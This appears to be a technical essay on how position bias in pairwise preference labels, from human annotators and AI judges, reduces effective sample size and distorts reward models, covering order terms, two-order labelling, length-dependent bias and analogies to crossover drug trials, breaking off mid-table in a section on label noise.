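Retuning β can restore the size of compressed gaps, but it can't restore the information that position bias removes from the labels. To compensate, a developer has to buy more labels or extract more information from the existing ones. The effective sample size is the number of unbiased labels that would carry the same information as the labels collected. Under random display order, it can be nearly as large as the number collected or as little as an eighth of it, depending partly on whether the developer recorded which response came first.

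### What one label is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, which here is the reward gap Δ. The information in independent labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is one divided by the square root of the total. If a label goes to response i with probability P, its information is

(rate at which P rises with Δ)² / P(1 − P).

The numerator is large when a small change in the gap changes many labels. The denominator is the variance of a single label, so noisier labels carry less information.

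For unbiased annotators, P = σ(Δ) rises with Δ at a rate of P(1 − P), so each label's information about Δ is also P(1 − P). This is 0.25 at a tie, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. With 400 labels on a nearly tied pair, the total information is about 100 and the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.1.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use the same quantity to choose which pairs developers should pay people to label. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each label contributes P(1 − P) multiplied by a matrix built from the differences between the two responses' features. They compare lopsided pairs to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

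### Near ties

In the shift model, the pooled preference probability rises near a tie at a rate of q(1 − q), where q is the first-choice share. Its variance is still ¼, because each response wins half the time. The information is therefore 4[q(1 − q)]², and dividing by the unbiased figure of ¼ gives the share that survives:

(4q(1 − q))².

A developer who knows the order can keep more of the information. At a tie, the first response wins with probability q, so the variance of a label with a known order is q(1 − q), which is smaller than ¼. The win probability changes with the gap at the same rate as before, so the information is q(1 − q), and the share that survives is 4q(1 − q). Including the order in the fit reduces the noise because it accounts for some of the first response's wins.

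| First-choice share q | Information kept, order ignored | Information kept, order modelled | Labels worth 10,000 unbiased ones, order ignored | Labels worth 10,000 unbiased ones, order modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 10,200 | 10,100 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 10,900 | 10,400 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 14,200 | 11,900 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.64 | 24,400 | 15,600 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 77,200 | 27,800 |

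When labelers choose the first response 70% of the time, a developer who ignores the order needs about 4,200 extra labels to match 10,000 unbiased ones. Modelling the order cuts that to 1,900. If all the pairs were near ties, ignoring the order would waste about $147,000 of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract, and modelling it would recover about $67,000 of that.

Randomizing response order and then ignoring it would greatly reduce the effective sample size for some AI judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the position bias of three judges by showing them pairs of summaries in both orders. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative numbers mean a lean toward the second summary. If these numbers are shifts in log-odds, near ties keep 99%, 85% and 10% of their information, respectively, when the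 order is ignored.

### Lopsided pairs

The table above overstates the loss for pairs in which one response is clearly better. Suppose the gap is 2 and the first-choice share is 80%. An unbiased annotator picks the better response 88% of the time, so most labels are predictable and provide little information about the size of the gap. With the bias, the better response wins 97% of the time when it comes first but only 65% when it comes second. Labels are therefore less informative when the better response comes first and more informative when it comes second, and the gain is larger than the loss.

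The next table compares this annotator with one who lapses on 20% of comparisons. From the third column on, each figure is the information in a label relative to that in an unbiased label at the same gap. The "modelled" columns assume the developer fits the right model and knows the shift or the lapse rate.

| Gap Δ | Unbiased label, relative to a tie | Shift (q = 80%), order ignored | Shift, order modelled | Lapse 20%, order ignored | Lapse, order modelled |
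|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 1.93 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

At a gap of 2, labels from the annotator with the shift carry 1.03 times as much information as unbiased labels when the order is ignored and 1.24 times as much when it is modelled. The gains at a gap of 4 are large only in relative terms, because an unbiased label there carries just 7% as much information as one at a tie.

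The 1.03 describes how precisely the labels measure the gap for someone who knows b and can undo the compression. The standard loss doesn't undo it, and would learn a gap of 1.44 instead of 2. At this gap, the bias also hurts a developer who only wants to know which response is better, because a pooled win rate of 81% is weaker evidence than one of 88%. Measured by the average log-likelihood ratio against a tie, each label gives 62% as much evidence as an unbiased one if the developer ignores the order, and 91% if they model it.

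Lapses never increase the information in a comparison. When the order is ignored, a near tie keeps (1 − λ)² of its information, where λ is the lapse rate. The share falls as the gap grows, because random clicks are most disruptive where careful annotators would almost always agree. At λ = 0.2, modelling the order raises the share only from 0.64 to 0.67 at a tie, but from 0.11 to 0.43 at a gap of 4. It helps because an annotator who lapses by clicking the first response can't produce a win for the second, so every win from second place is a real judgment.

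### The order term

The usual way to model order is the term that Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a statistics package, writes the model in a form equivalent to

log-odds that i beats j = Δ + bz,

where z is 1 if i came first and −1 if j did. In a reward model, the penalty for each label becomes −ln σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one + bz), with z = 1 if the annotator saw the chosen response first. Training fits b together with the rest of the model, and the developer drops it at prediction time.

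If each row of the data lists the first-shown response first, z is always 1 and b becomes a constant added to every comparison. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) notes that paired-comparison models typically describe order effects with such an intercept. Sources define the order parameter differently. Glickman's equals 2b, and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* adds its parameter to the second item, so a bias toward the first item makes it negative.

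The fit chooses b so that the model predicts as many wins for first-shown responses as the annotators gave them, as Butler and Whelan show for home teams in sport. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, give a simple update for γ = e^b, the factor by which being shown first multiplies a response's odds of winning. The update divides the number of first-shown wins by a sum over comparisons computed from the current estimates. For 1,000 comparisons between equally good responses, of which the first response won 600, the update converges when γ = 600(γ + 1)/1,000, which gives γ = 1.5, or b ≈ 0.41.

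The R guide fits baseball results for seven teams with and without this term. The estimated home advantage is 0.30, so a home team would beat an equal opponent 57.5% of the time. Adding the term raises Milwaukee's estimated strength, measured relative to Baltimore, from 1.58 to 1.62, and its standard error from 0.343 to 0.347. The strength rises by 2.4% and the error by 1.2%, so the ratio of strength to error improves by about 1.2%. About 2.4% more games would give the same improvement. For near ties, the formulas above predict a gain of 1/(4q(1 − q)), or 2.3%. The standard error rises only because the fit no longer shrinks the gaps between teams, which makes the whole scale larger.

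### Why a balanced design makes the term almost free

Estimating an extra parameter usually makes the others less precise. Here the effect is negligible if the display order is balanced, because the estimates of Δ and b use different contrasts in the data. The estimate of Δ depends on how often i wins in total, and the estimate of b depends on how often the first response wins. Bush, Street and Burgess prove a general version of this in *Optimal Designs for Stated Choice Experiments that Incorporate Position Effects*, for experiments in which people choose between products described by attributes. If all the products are equally attractive and each level of each attribute appears equally often in each position, attribute effects and position effects can be estimated independently.

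When two responses are nearly tied and response i appears first in a share s of the comparisons, estimating b from the same comparisons leaves a fraction 4s(1 − s) of the information about the gap. That fraction is 0.99 at 55%, 0.95 at 61%, 0.64 at 80% and zero at 100%, which is the earlier problem of an interface that always puts one model first. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for correcting position bias in AI judges, makes the more general point that once order is a variable in the model, whether the data can separate it from quality depends on the design of the comparisons.

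Bush and colleagues' result assumes equal merits. For a single pair fitted alone, with a merit gap of 2 and a first-choice share of 80%, having to estimate the position bias b as well as the gap would cut the information from 1.24 to 0.53 times its value without bias. But a labelling project fits one b to all its data. With 10,000 near ties and a first-choice share of 70%, the standard error of b is about 0.02, so b is practically known.

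Bush and colleagues quote the statistician H. A. David's advice that balancing the order seems to be enough "unless the effects are large or are of interest in themselves". The table for near ties gives some idea of what "large" means: modelling the order instead of ignoring it increases the effective sample size by 4% when the first-choice share is 60%, by 19% at 70%, and by 56% at 80%. I would record the order even where balancing looks sufficient, because storing it takes only one bit per label and nobody knows the first-choice share in advance.

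The bit z has to record the order in which the annotator saw the responses. If someone shuffles the response columns before saving the file and sets z from the new order, the fitted b will be close to zero however biased the annotators were, and it will look as if there was no bias.

The order term also assumes that position bias is a shift b that is the same for every pair. Under a 20% lapse rate, fitting b separately to pairs with different gaps would instead give about 0.41 at a tie, 0.69 at a gap of 2 and 1.46 at a gap of 4. A developer can therefore check the assumption by fitting one b to close pairs and another to lopsided ones. If the second is much larger, the annotators are probably lapsing, and the lapse model will recover more than the order term.

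### Showdown's intercept

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that includes a term of this kind. People chat with a language model they choose, and the app occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, they see two answers side by side, one from the model they were already using and one from an opponent, without the models' names. They choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad", and either kind of tie counts as half a win in the fit.

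Scale AI adds a fixed intercept to the Bradley-Terry model, along with an indicator for the model already in the conversation. Its chart of wins by response length treats the first model in each comparison as the left one, so the intercept measures how much people lean left or right when all else in the Bradley-Terry model is equal. Scale AI doesn't interpret the intercept this way or report its value. The fit can separate the intercept from the indicator only if the model already in the conversation sometimes appears on the left and sometimes on the right.

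Showdown counts one model as better than another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. On its September 2025 leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat led with 1,112.6 points, and the lower end of its interval was 1,105.3. Claude Opus 4.1 had 1,093.6 points, and the upper end of its interval was 1,102.6. GPT-5 Chat therefore held first place alone, but the gap between the intervals was only 2.7 points.

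Suppose those figures came from users without a position bias. If the same number of users had instead chosen the left answer in 70% of ties and the fit had no intercept, the 19-point lead would have shrunk to about 16 points. The intervals would have stayed the same width and overlapped, so the two models would have shared first place. With an intercept, the lead would have stayed at 19 points and the intervals would have widened by about 9%, which is not enough to make them overlap.

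These data probably support only one intercept, shared by all participants. About 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, far too few to estimate the per-annotator terms discussed earlier. *LLMAdBench* also uses a shared order term, along with Davidson's tie parameter, to estimate which placement of an advertisement people prefer.

### Labelling each pair in both orders

A developer can also have two people label each pair, one in each order. In the shift model, the odds that i beats j are e^(Δ+b) when i comes first and e^(Δ−b) when it comes second. If the two people judge independently, the odds of i winning both times rather than j winning both times are the product of these, e^(2Δ). The shift b cancels out, so half the log of these odds is the true gap Δ, and the developer doesn't need to estimate b.

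With a first-choice share of 80% and a gap of 1, i wins both comparisons in about 371 of 1,000 pairs and j wins both in about 50. The ratio is 7.4, its logarithm is 2, and half of that is the true gap. Each response wins once in the other 579 pairs, which this method discards. Near a tie, it still keeps a fraction 4q(1 − q) of the information per label that unbiased labels would give, where q is the first-choice share. Modelling the order keeps the same fraction.

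Training with the standard loss on all the labels reaches the same effective sample size when two responses are nearly tied, because each response appears first exactly once, so random ordering adds no noise. The learned reward gaps are still compressed.

Market researchers use a similar filter when people compare the same two products twice. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's argues that dropping the people who switch has the same effect on sensitivity as a larger sample, since their random answers pull the result toward 50/50. That is a misleading way to describe the gain in the two-order design, where dropping pairs that split evenly doesn't change the lead because each pair adds one win to each side. Dropping them changes the estimate of the noise, which is too high if the test treats every answer as an independent coin flip.

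Filtering out comparisons where the choice changes with the order can matter a lot for AI judges. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B's choice depended on the order in 72% of the comparisons that included its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of those that included other models' descriptions. It chose its own descriptions over the human-written ones 63% of the time overall, and 83% of the time in comparisons it decided the same way in both orders. It appeared to favour its own writing about 20 points less than other models' writing before filtering, and about 2 points more after.

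Those filtered percentages don't translate directly into reward gaps, because an AI judge's two answers are hardly independent. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates seven political science studies, sent 493 comparisons to a model a second time, unchanged, and got the same winner in 98.6% of them. Repeating a comparison in the same order therefore gave the researchers almost no new information. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of comparisons in one study and 8.5% in another. This position effect was small enough that scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98.

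An annotator who sees the same pair twice may also form the same impression both times. If an annotator with a first-choice share of 70% keeps exactly the same impression of a near tie, the two labels together are worth 1.18 unbiased labels, compared with 1.68 from two independent annotators. The second label should come from a different annotator, with the two orders randomly assigned between them.

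### A second label or a new pair

Anything peculiar to a pair affects every label on it. Suppose a developer wants to learn how much people value a feature such as cited sources. People will favour the response with sources more strongly in some pairs than in others, for reasons unrelated to the sources. Only labels on new pairs can average out those differences. Shen and colleagues' formula also implies that a new pair is preferable, since a repeated label adds no new difference in features. They recommend comparisons that are both varied and uncertain.

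Whether a new pair or a second label on an old pair gives more information about the feature depends on how much the pairs vary. If the gaps of pairs with the same feature have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer ignores the order, the two methods are equally informative at a first-choice share of about 70%. A new pair gives more information below that share, and a second label gives more above it, because the bias then adds more noise than the differences between pairs. If the developer records and models the order, a new pair gives more information at any first-choice share, by roughly 10% to 20% in this example.

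So for human labels, it is usually better to record the order and spend the money on new pairs. But labelling each pair in both orders, unlike adding an order term, works even when the shift b varies from pair to pair. If b is 0.2 for short answers and 1 for long ones, it still cancels within each pair. As with random order, though, b has to stay the same when the two responses are swapped.

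## When the bias depends on length and other features

Random order and two-order labelling both depend on the assumption that coming first helps each response in a pair equally. That assumption may be false, which is the main reason to doubt that randomizing makes position bias harmless. Annotators who have just read 800 words might skim whatever comes next, so a long answer would gain more from coming first than a short one. The extra gain wouldn't cancel under random order, and the reward model would learn to favour long answers no matter how many labels the developer bought.

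### Two parts of the bias

Let b_ij be the log-odds that response i gains from coming first against j, and b_ji the log-odds that j gains from coming first against i. The shift model assumed that these were equal. If they aren't, two new quantities describe them:

u = (b_ij + b_ji)/2 and v = (b_ij − b_ji)/2.

Swapping the names of the two responses leaves u unchanged and reverses the sign of v. The log-odds that i wins are then

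Δ + u + v when i comes first, and Δ − u + v when i comes second.

With random order, u acts like the shift b of the earlier sections. It shrinks reward gaps and wastes labels but favours neither response. The v term has the same sign in both orders, so randomizing does not cancel it. The pooled preference probability is the same as it would be with a shift u and a reward gap of Δ + v, so the reward model ranks i above j whenever Δ + v is positive, even if i is the worse response.

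Suppose the first-place advantage grows by 0.4 for every 500 words in the response that comes first, and i is 500 words longer than j. Then b_ij exceeds b_ji by 0.4, and v is 0.2. For example, i might have 750 words and j 250, with annotators leaning 0.2 towards the first response when it is the long one and 0.2 away from it when it is the short one. If u is zero, i then wins 55% of comparisons in either order. Across both orders, annotators choose the first response exactly half the time, so checking first-choice rates would reveal no bias.

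If u is 0.41 instead, i wins 64.7% of ties from first place and 44.9% from second, or 54.8% overall, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.19 between two equally good answers. If the shorter answer were better by 0.1, careful annotators would choose it 52.5% of the time, but the reward model would still score the longer one higher.

Training can turn a small v into a strong preference for the longer answer. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either of two equally good answers (u = 0), and position bias only adds noise, the answers stay equally likely whatever the strength β of the drift penalty. But with v = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the policy ends up writing the longer one 88% of the time. Lowering β to undo compression makes this worse, because it magnifies the effect of v along with that of the real gaps.

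Checking how well the reward model fits won't reveal the problem, because a Bradley-Terry model can represent this bias perfectly. In this example, v is 0.2 for every 500 words of difference in length, which is the same as adding 0.2 to an answer's reward for every 500 words it contains.

### What order-swapped labels can't separate

A developer who records the display order, or labels every pair in both orders, can estimate u and Δ + v for each kind of pair. Half the difference between i's log-odds in the two orders is u, and the average of the two log-odds is Δ + v. The labels can't separate Δ from v, because any two values with the same sum produce the same choice probabilities. For example, Δ = 0 with v = 0.2, Δ = 0.2 with v = 0, and Δ = −0.3 with v = 0.5 all fit the labels equally well.

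The way u changes with length isn't enough to work out v, because the first-place advantage could depend on the length of either response. The table shows four possibilities, with the change in the advantage per 500 words in each response.

| Change per 500 words in the first response | Change per 500 words in the second response | Growth in u per 500 words of average length | v when i is 500 words longer |
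|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first three rows have the same u, but v favours the longer answer in one, neither answer in another and the shorter answer in the third. The third row would result if annotators read the first response properly but stopped partway through the second, so that a long answer lost more of its content when it came second. In the last row, u doesn't change with length, and the annotators' choices look exactly like a simple preference for longer answers.

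To separate Δ from v, the developer needs evidence from outside the comparisons. One source is ratings of single responses, because a person who sees only one response can't favour it for its position. The raters should be different people from those who made the comparisons. Since rating points and log-odds are different units, the developer has to compare the ratios between features' values. Suppose that in the comparisons 500 extra words are worth 0.2 and a correct citation is worth 0.8. If the words are also worth a quarter as much as the citation in the single-response ratings, v is probably near zero. If the words add nothing to those ratings, v could account for the whole 0.2.

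Expert verdicts work similarly. If experts with plenty of time judge a set of pairs to be ties, and ordinary annotators choose the longer answer in 55% of them under random order, the 5 points above 50% are a distortion by the experts' standard. For mathematics or code, a checkable answer can replace the expert.

The developer could also change the layout, which should change u and v but not Δ. Chi and colleagues did this in Copilot Arena. Code editors usually show a suggested completion as grey "ghost text" that continues the line the programmer is typing. With two completions stacked, the top one would have been partly ghost text and the bottom one entirely ghost text, which confused pilot users. The researchers repeated the first line in the top completion so that both looked alike. The original mismatch could easily have depended on length, since the first line is all of a one-line completion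 but only a small part of a long one.

If two layouts give different values for length, at least one has a nonzero v, though the difference doesn't show which. About 1,600 labels per layout would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 if every pair were a near tie whose responses differed in length by 500 words. Ordinary pairs would require more labels.

### Distortion or preference

Suppose 500 extra words add nothing to a response's estimated value when people rate responses one at a time, but add 0.2 when people compare two responses. The single-response ratings aren't necessarily right. Someone who compares two answers may notice that the longer one covers a case the shorter one leaves out, while someone who reads only the shorter answer may not notice the omission. The 0.2 would then be a real preference revealed by the comparison, and it would belong in Δ.

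People also have to read one response first, so every comparison has an order. One could define the reward gap as the average log-odds over the two orders. Then v is zero by definition, and random order can do no harm beyond compression and wasted labels.

The trouble with this definition is that chatbot users usually see only one answer. They gain nothing from a long answer's length if it won because reading it left the annotator too tired to read the other one, but they may well gain something if it won because it taught the annotator what a thorough answer looks like. Both cases produce the same labels, but most annotators would presumably stand by their choice only in the second.

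*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares people's pairwise preferences with rubric scores, illustrates how hard the line is to draw. Its better outputs were usually longer. The researchers regenerated the worse output in each pair to reverse the length order, usually making the worse output longer, and had returning annotators judge 300 matched pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the better output's advantage above chance was associated with length. They don't call this a bias, because length and quality may be inherently correlated. Their method changes the text but not the order, so it measures the effect of length on Δ + v together.

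Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, argue that training exaggerates a format even if people genuinely prefer it, because a policy can add bold text or lists far more easily than it can improve its content. This is a good reason to measure how much the reward depends on length, whatever the cause. Their argument doesn't show how much of that dependence to remove, and removing all of it would penalize answers that are long because the question needs it.

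### Long answers and smaller gaps

A bias that grows with length affects prompts unequally even when v is zero. Suppose two answers have equal length, and the first-place advantage again starts at zero and grows by 0.4 for every 500 words in the first answer. Neither answer gains from its length, but u is larger for long pairs than for short ones.

| Words in each answer | u | First-choice share in ties | Learned gap for a true gap of 1 | Information kept near a tie, order ignored |
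|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1,500 | 1.20 | 77% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 2,500 | 2.00 | 88% | 0.45 | 0.18 |

With β = 1 and even starting odds, the policy would choose the better of two answers 73% of the time when they are 100 words long, but 61% of the time when they are 2,500 words long. It would improve less on reports and essays than on quick questions, and no single β would be right for both.

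Unlike v, this problem can be solved using the labels. The developer can let the order term grow with the average length of the two responses, fit it along with the reward, and drop it at prediction time. Using the length of the first response instead would be a mistake, because that would mean assuming the first row of the earlier table and taking 0.2 off an answer's reward for every 500 words. If the second row were true, this would create a bias against long answers where none existed.

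### Unequal carryover in drug trials

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In a two-period crossover trial, each patient takes treatments A and B one after the other, in random order. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* explains that using both orders separates the effect of the treatment from the effect of the period.

Suppose drug A lowers pain by 10 points, B is a placebo with no effect, and pain falls by 3 extra points in the second period whatever the patient takes. Patients who start with A improve by 10 points in the first period and 3 in the second, a difference of 7 in A's favour. Patients who start with B improve by 0 and then 13, a difference of 13 in A's favour. The two differences average to 10, which is A's true advantage, so the period effect cancels, as u does.

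Now suppose 4 points of A's effect last into the next period. Patients who start with A improve by 10 and then 7, a difference of 3, and the average for the two groups drops to 8 because some of the drug's effect is counted toward the placebo. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the same problem with an active drug and a placebo. The estimate is off by 2, half the difference between A's carryover and B's, just as v is half the difference between b_ij and b_ji. If both treatments carried over equally, the error would be zero.

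The standard early reference is James Grizzle's 1965 article in *Biometrics*, which SAS's *Grizzle's Two-Period Changeover Design* cites for its worked example. Grizzle's method first tests for unequal carryover and, if there is evidence of any, uses only the data from the first period, before anything could carry over. In 1966, Poulton and Freeman warned in *Unwanted asymmetrical transfer effects in balanced experimental designs* that balanced experiments on people are also vulnerable to unequal carryover.

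A crossover trial measures each patient twice, while a preference label records only which response won. The nearest equivalent of Grizzle's first-period data would be ratings that annotators give the first response before they see the second. These ratings would be free of carryover but noisier, because comparing two responses would mean comparing ratings from different people.

The noise is a serious problem in medicine too. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* reports simulated crossover trials in which adding a carryover term cut the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 33% to 16% when there was no carryover. With carryover set at 25%, leaving the term out biased the estimate by about 26%. *Carryover a Never Ending Story*, by the drug-trial consultancy BEBAC, argues that the data can't reveal carryover, so the size of the bias remains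 unknown.

Carryover is less of a concern in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986), which calculated how much of it would make a trial with separate groups preferable to a crossover trial, and concluded that in many situations the amount is large and unlikely to occur. This reassurance doesn't apply to reward modelling, because the datasets are much larger. For near ties that differ by 500 words, a v of 0.2 equals one standard error after about 100 labels. Beyond that, more labels narrow the reward model's estimate around the wrong value.

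### Evidence from human annotators

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether people's position bias in comparing AI responses depends on length, formatting or quality. *FiRE* (2026), which evaluates machine translation, gives one reason. It tested position bias only in language models because people might remember a pair when they saw it again in reverse, and it invited others to solve this problem. Showing the two orders to different people avoids the memory problem but would measure only u.

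The closest experiment, in *First Impressions* (2026), concerns online shopping. Participants read an AI summary and a set of user reviews in one order or the other, then rated their attitude to the product and their intention to buy it. The AI summary moved their ratings more when it came first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position. If a choice between two chatbot responses worked like this, with one response gaining 0.4 from coming first and the other gaining nothing, u and v would both be 0.2. However, participants weren't choosing between the texts, and the researchers describe the breakdown of results by source as exploratory.

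There is some evidence that u grows with the amount of reading. In August 2009, Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of chronologically. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change to study position bias and found that people's preference for the first-listed answer increased with the number of answers on the page. An earlier study of the same change, which apparently pooled all the data, had found no significant position bias. Pooling can therefore hide a bias that varies with the amount of reading.

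This matters for interpreting *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which found no overall bias toward the first or second response. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, with the left-right order randomized and the text blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it. If the test counted all the roughly 2,940 usable judgments, the share choosing the first response was within about half a percentage point of 50%, with a margin of error under 2 points. The paper doesn't report whether this share varied with length. The responses averaged under 150 words, so even if it had tested for this, growth in u of 0.4 per 500 words would have been less than two standard errors from zero.

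They did find that annotators often skip the ends of responses, and skip more words in the response they reject (21.7 on average, against 15.6 in the one they choose). This could penalize long answers more in one position than in the other. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the gaze and mouse movements of crowdworkers who compared two responses side by side. People read the left response faster than the right. They focused on the opening words of the right response, but on the end of the first line and the lines after it in the left response. They also read long responses more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. How people read therefore depends on both side and length, which makes a nonzero v plausible, but the analysis doesn't establish which side people choose more often.

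In large collections of votes, longer answers do better. In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones. These differences don't establish that voters favor length or lists themselves, because better models may write longer, tidier answers.

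In Scale AI's length figures for Showdown, the left response won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) shorter than the right one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures leave out ties, so the fact that they don't add up to 100% isn't evidence that the sides differ. If 13% of votes were ties at both lengths, a preference for longer responses that didn't depend on position would produce exactly these numbers. If 20% were ties, the numbers would imply a lean to the left with a u of about 0.27. In either case, v can't be estimated from these figures.

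These are raw win rates, and they may partly reflect an advantage for the model already in the conversation. People may prefer a familiar style, or an answer that suits the conversation so far. If that model appeared more often on one side, or tended to write shorter answers than its opponents, its advantage would look like an effect of side or length. Controlling for length in one version of Showdown's ranking moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. That correction removes the whole effect of length, including any part that reflects better answers.

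Showdown also streams both answers at once, so a short answer will often finish before a long one. If people start with whichever answer finishes first, length determines the reading order even when the sides are randomized. A bias of 0.2 toward the answer read first would then favor the shorter answer in every comparison. However, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, which Scale AI suggests they may associate with more careful thought.

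A consistent tilt can matter even when it affects few labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on about 71,600 pairs, after removing those that contained lists. It scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs that were otherwise identical. Adding about 100 pairs that differed only in format, and in which the version with a list always won, raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%. These pairs are a much purer signal than a v of 0.2 would be, but they show why a tilt is worse than noise that cancels. This is separate from the tendency of reward models to rely more on length as labels get noisier.

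### Evidence from AI judges

Evidence from AI judges can't replace the missing human data. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* found that order affects many language models' judgments differently from people's, and that newer models have stronger biases than their predecessors.

The size of an AI judge's position bias depends on the quality being judged. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges saw each pair of responses in both orders. When assessing relevance, they chose the first slot both times in 17.9% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 2.9%. For naturalness, the figures were 13.2% and 8.6%. The benchmark also allows a rough comparison with human verdicts. When human annotators declared a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. This suggests that judges favor length more than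 people do, but *PRIMEAPE* reports position and length separately, so it can't show whether response order causes the judges' preference for length.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, looked for causes of position bias in 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. They fitted a regression and measured how much leaving out each factor worsened its AIC, a score that balances fit against complexity. For the direction of the bias, leaving out the judge's identity worsened the score by 1,462 points, and leaving out the length of the answers worsened it by 15. They conclude that length hardly matters, but their length variable was an average, so the regression didn't test whether a judge leans toward the first response more when that response is longer.

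They also report that judges are more consistent across the two orders when the answers differ more in quality. This is partly a result of how they measure the quality gap. They define it by how far a model's win rate is from 50%, and they count a judgment that changes with the order as half a win for each side. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore give every model a win rate of 50% and a quality gap of zero. The shift model predicts the rest of the pattern with a constant u, so the pattern isn't evidence that u depends on quality.

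On average, whether the judge wrote one of the texts seems to have little effect on how often order decides the choice. In four sets of comparisons in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, order decided 42% of the items that included the judge's own writing and 41% of the others. But Llama 3.1 70B's choices depended on order far more often when its own product descriptions were involved. These shares reflect u and provide no information about v.

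*Tampered ML* (2026) comes closer to a setting where v is measurable. Its judges chose between original machine learning research and a version with a planted flaw, so the researchers knew which was better. Judges often chose the original in one order but not the other. When this happened, the more capable models had usually found the flaw in the order they got right (92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6). Even when a judge was right both times, the order often changed its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Making the flawed version longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half would show whether the judges' errors favour the longer version after averaging over both orders.

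## What trained reward models lose under label noise

Apart from the experiments by Nishimori and colleagues, the losses described so far come from formulas that assume simple annotators and, mostly, unlimited data. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a reward model on labels with a simulated position bias. Several researchers have swapped labels at random and measured how much worse the reward models got, with the most detailed test in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). When display order is random, position bias acts much like random swaps, so these results apply to it once we convert the bias into a flip rate.

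### Position bias as a flip rate

Flipping a share ρ of all labels at random multiplies small reward gaps by 1 − 2ρ. Lapses, as before, equal a flip rate of half the lapse rate. Near a tie, a shift with a first-choice share of q equals a flip rate of

ρ = (2q − 1)² / 2.

This rate falls as the gap grows. At a share of 80%, it is 18% near a tie, 10% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 4.

By this measure, the position biases in most human chatbot data look small. In HelpSteer2, Response 2 won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner. That lead would be equivalent to a 3% flip rate if lapses caused all of it, and to less than 1% if a shift did. *PRISM-X* (2026), in which people ranked responses from four models shown in random order, reports only a mild preference for responses on the right. Language models simulating users strongly favored the first response.

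Some human biases are much larger. The 86% share for the top completion in Copilot Arena corresponds to a flip rate near a tie of 26% under the shift model and 36% under the lapse model. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed people four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. With two responses, four-to-one odds would give the favored position an 80% share. Group totals can hide biases this large when annotators lean in opposite directions.

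### Random swaps in HH-RLHF

Wu's reason for corrupting labels was choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. In the same paper, 50 crowdworkers compared pairs of AI responses, and the next page sometimes presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of the 200 switches.

The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human choices between two assistant responses, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on these labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. One was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, trained with five random seeds per condition. The other was Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters,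 trained with three.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher, fell slowly. The table gives DeBERTa's losses, with the position biases that would shrink small gaps equally:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (points) | Equivalent lapse rate | Equivalent first-choice share (shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
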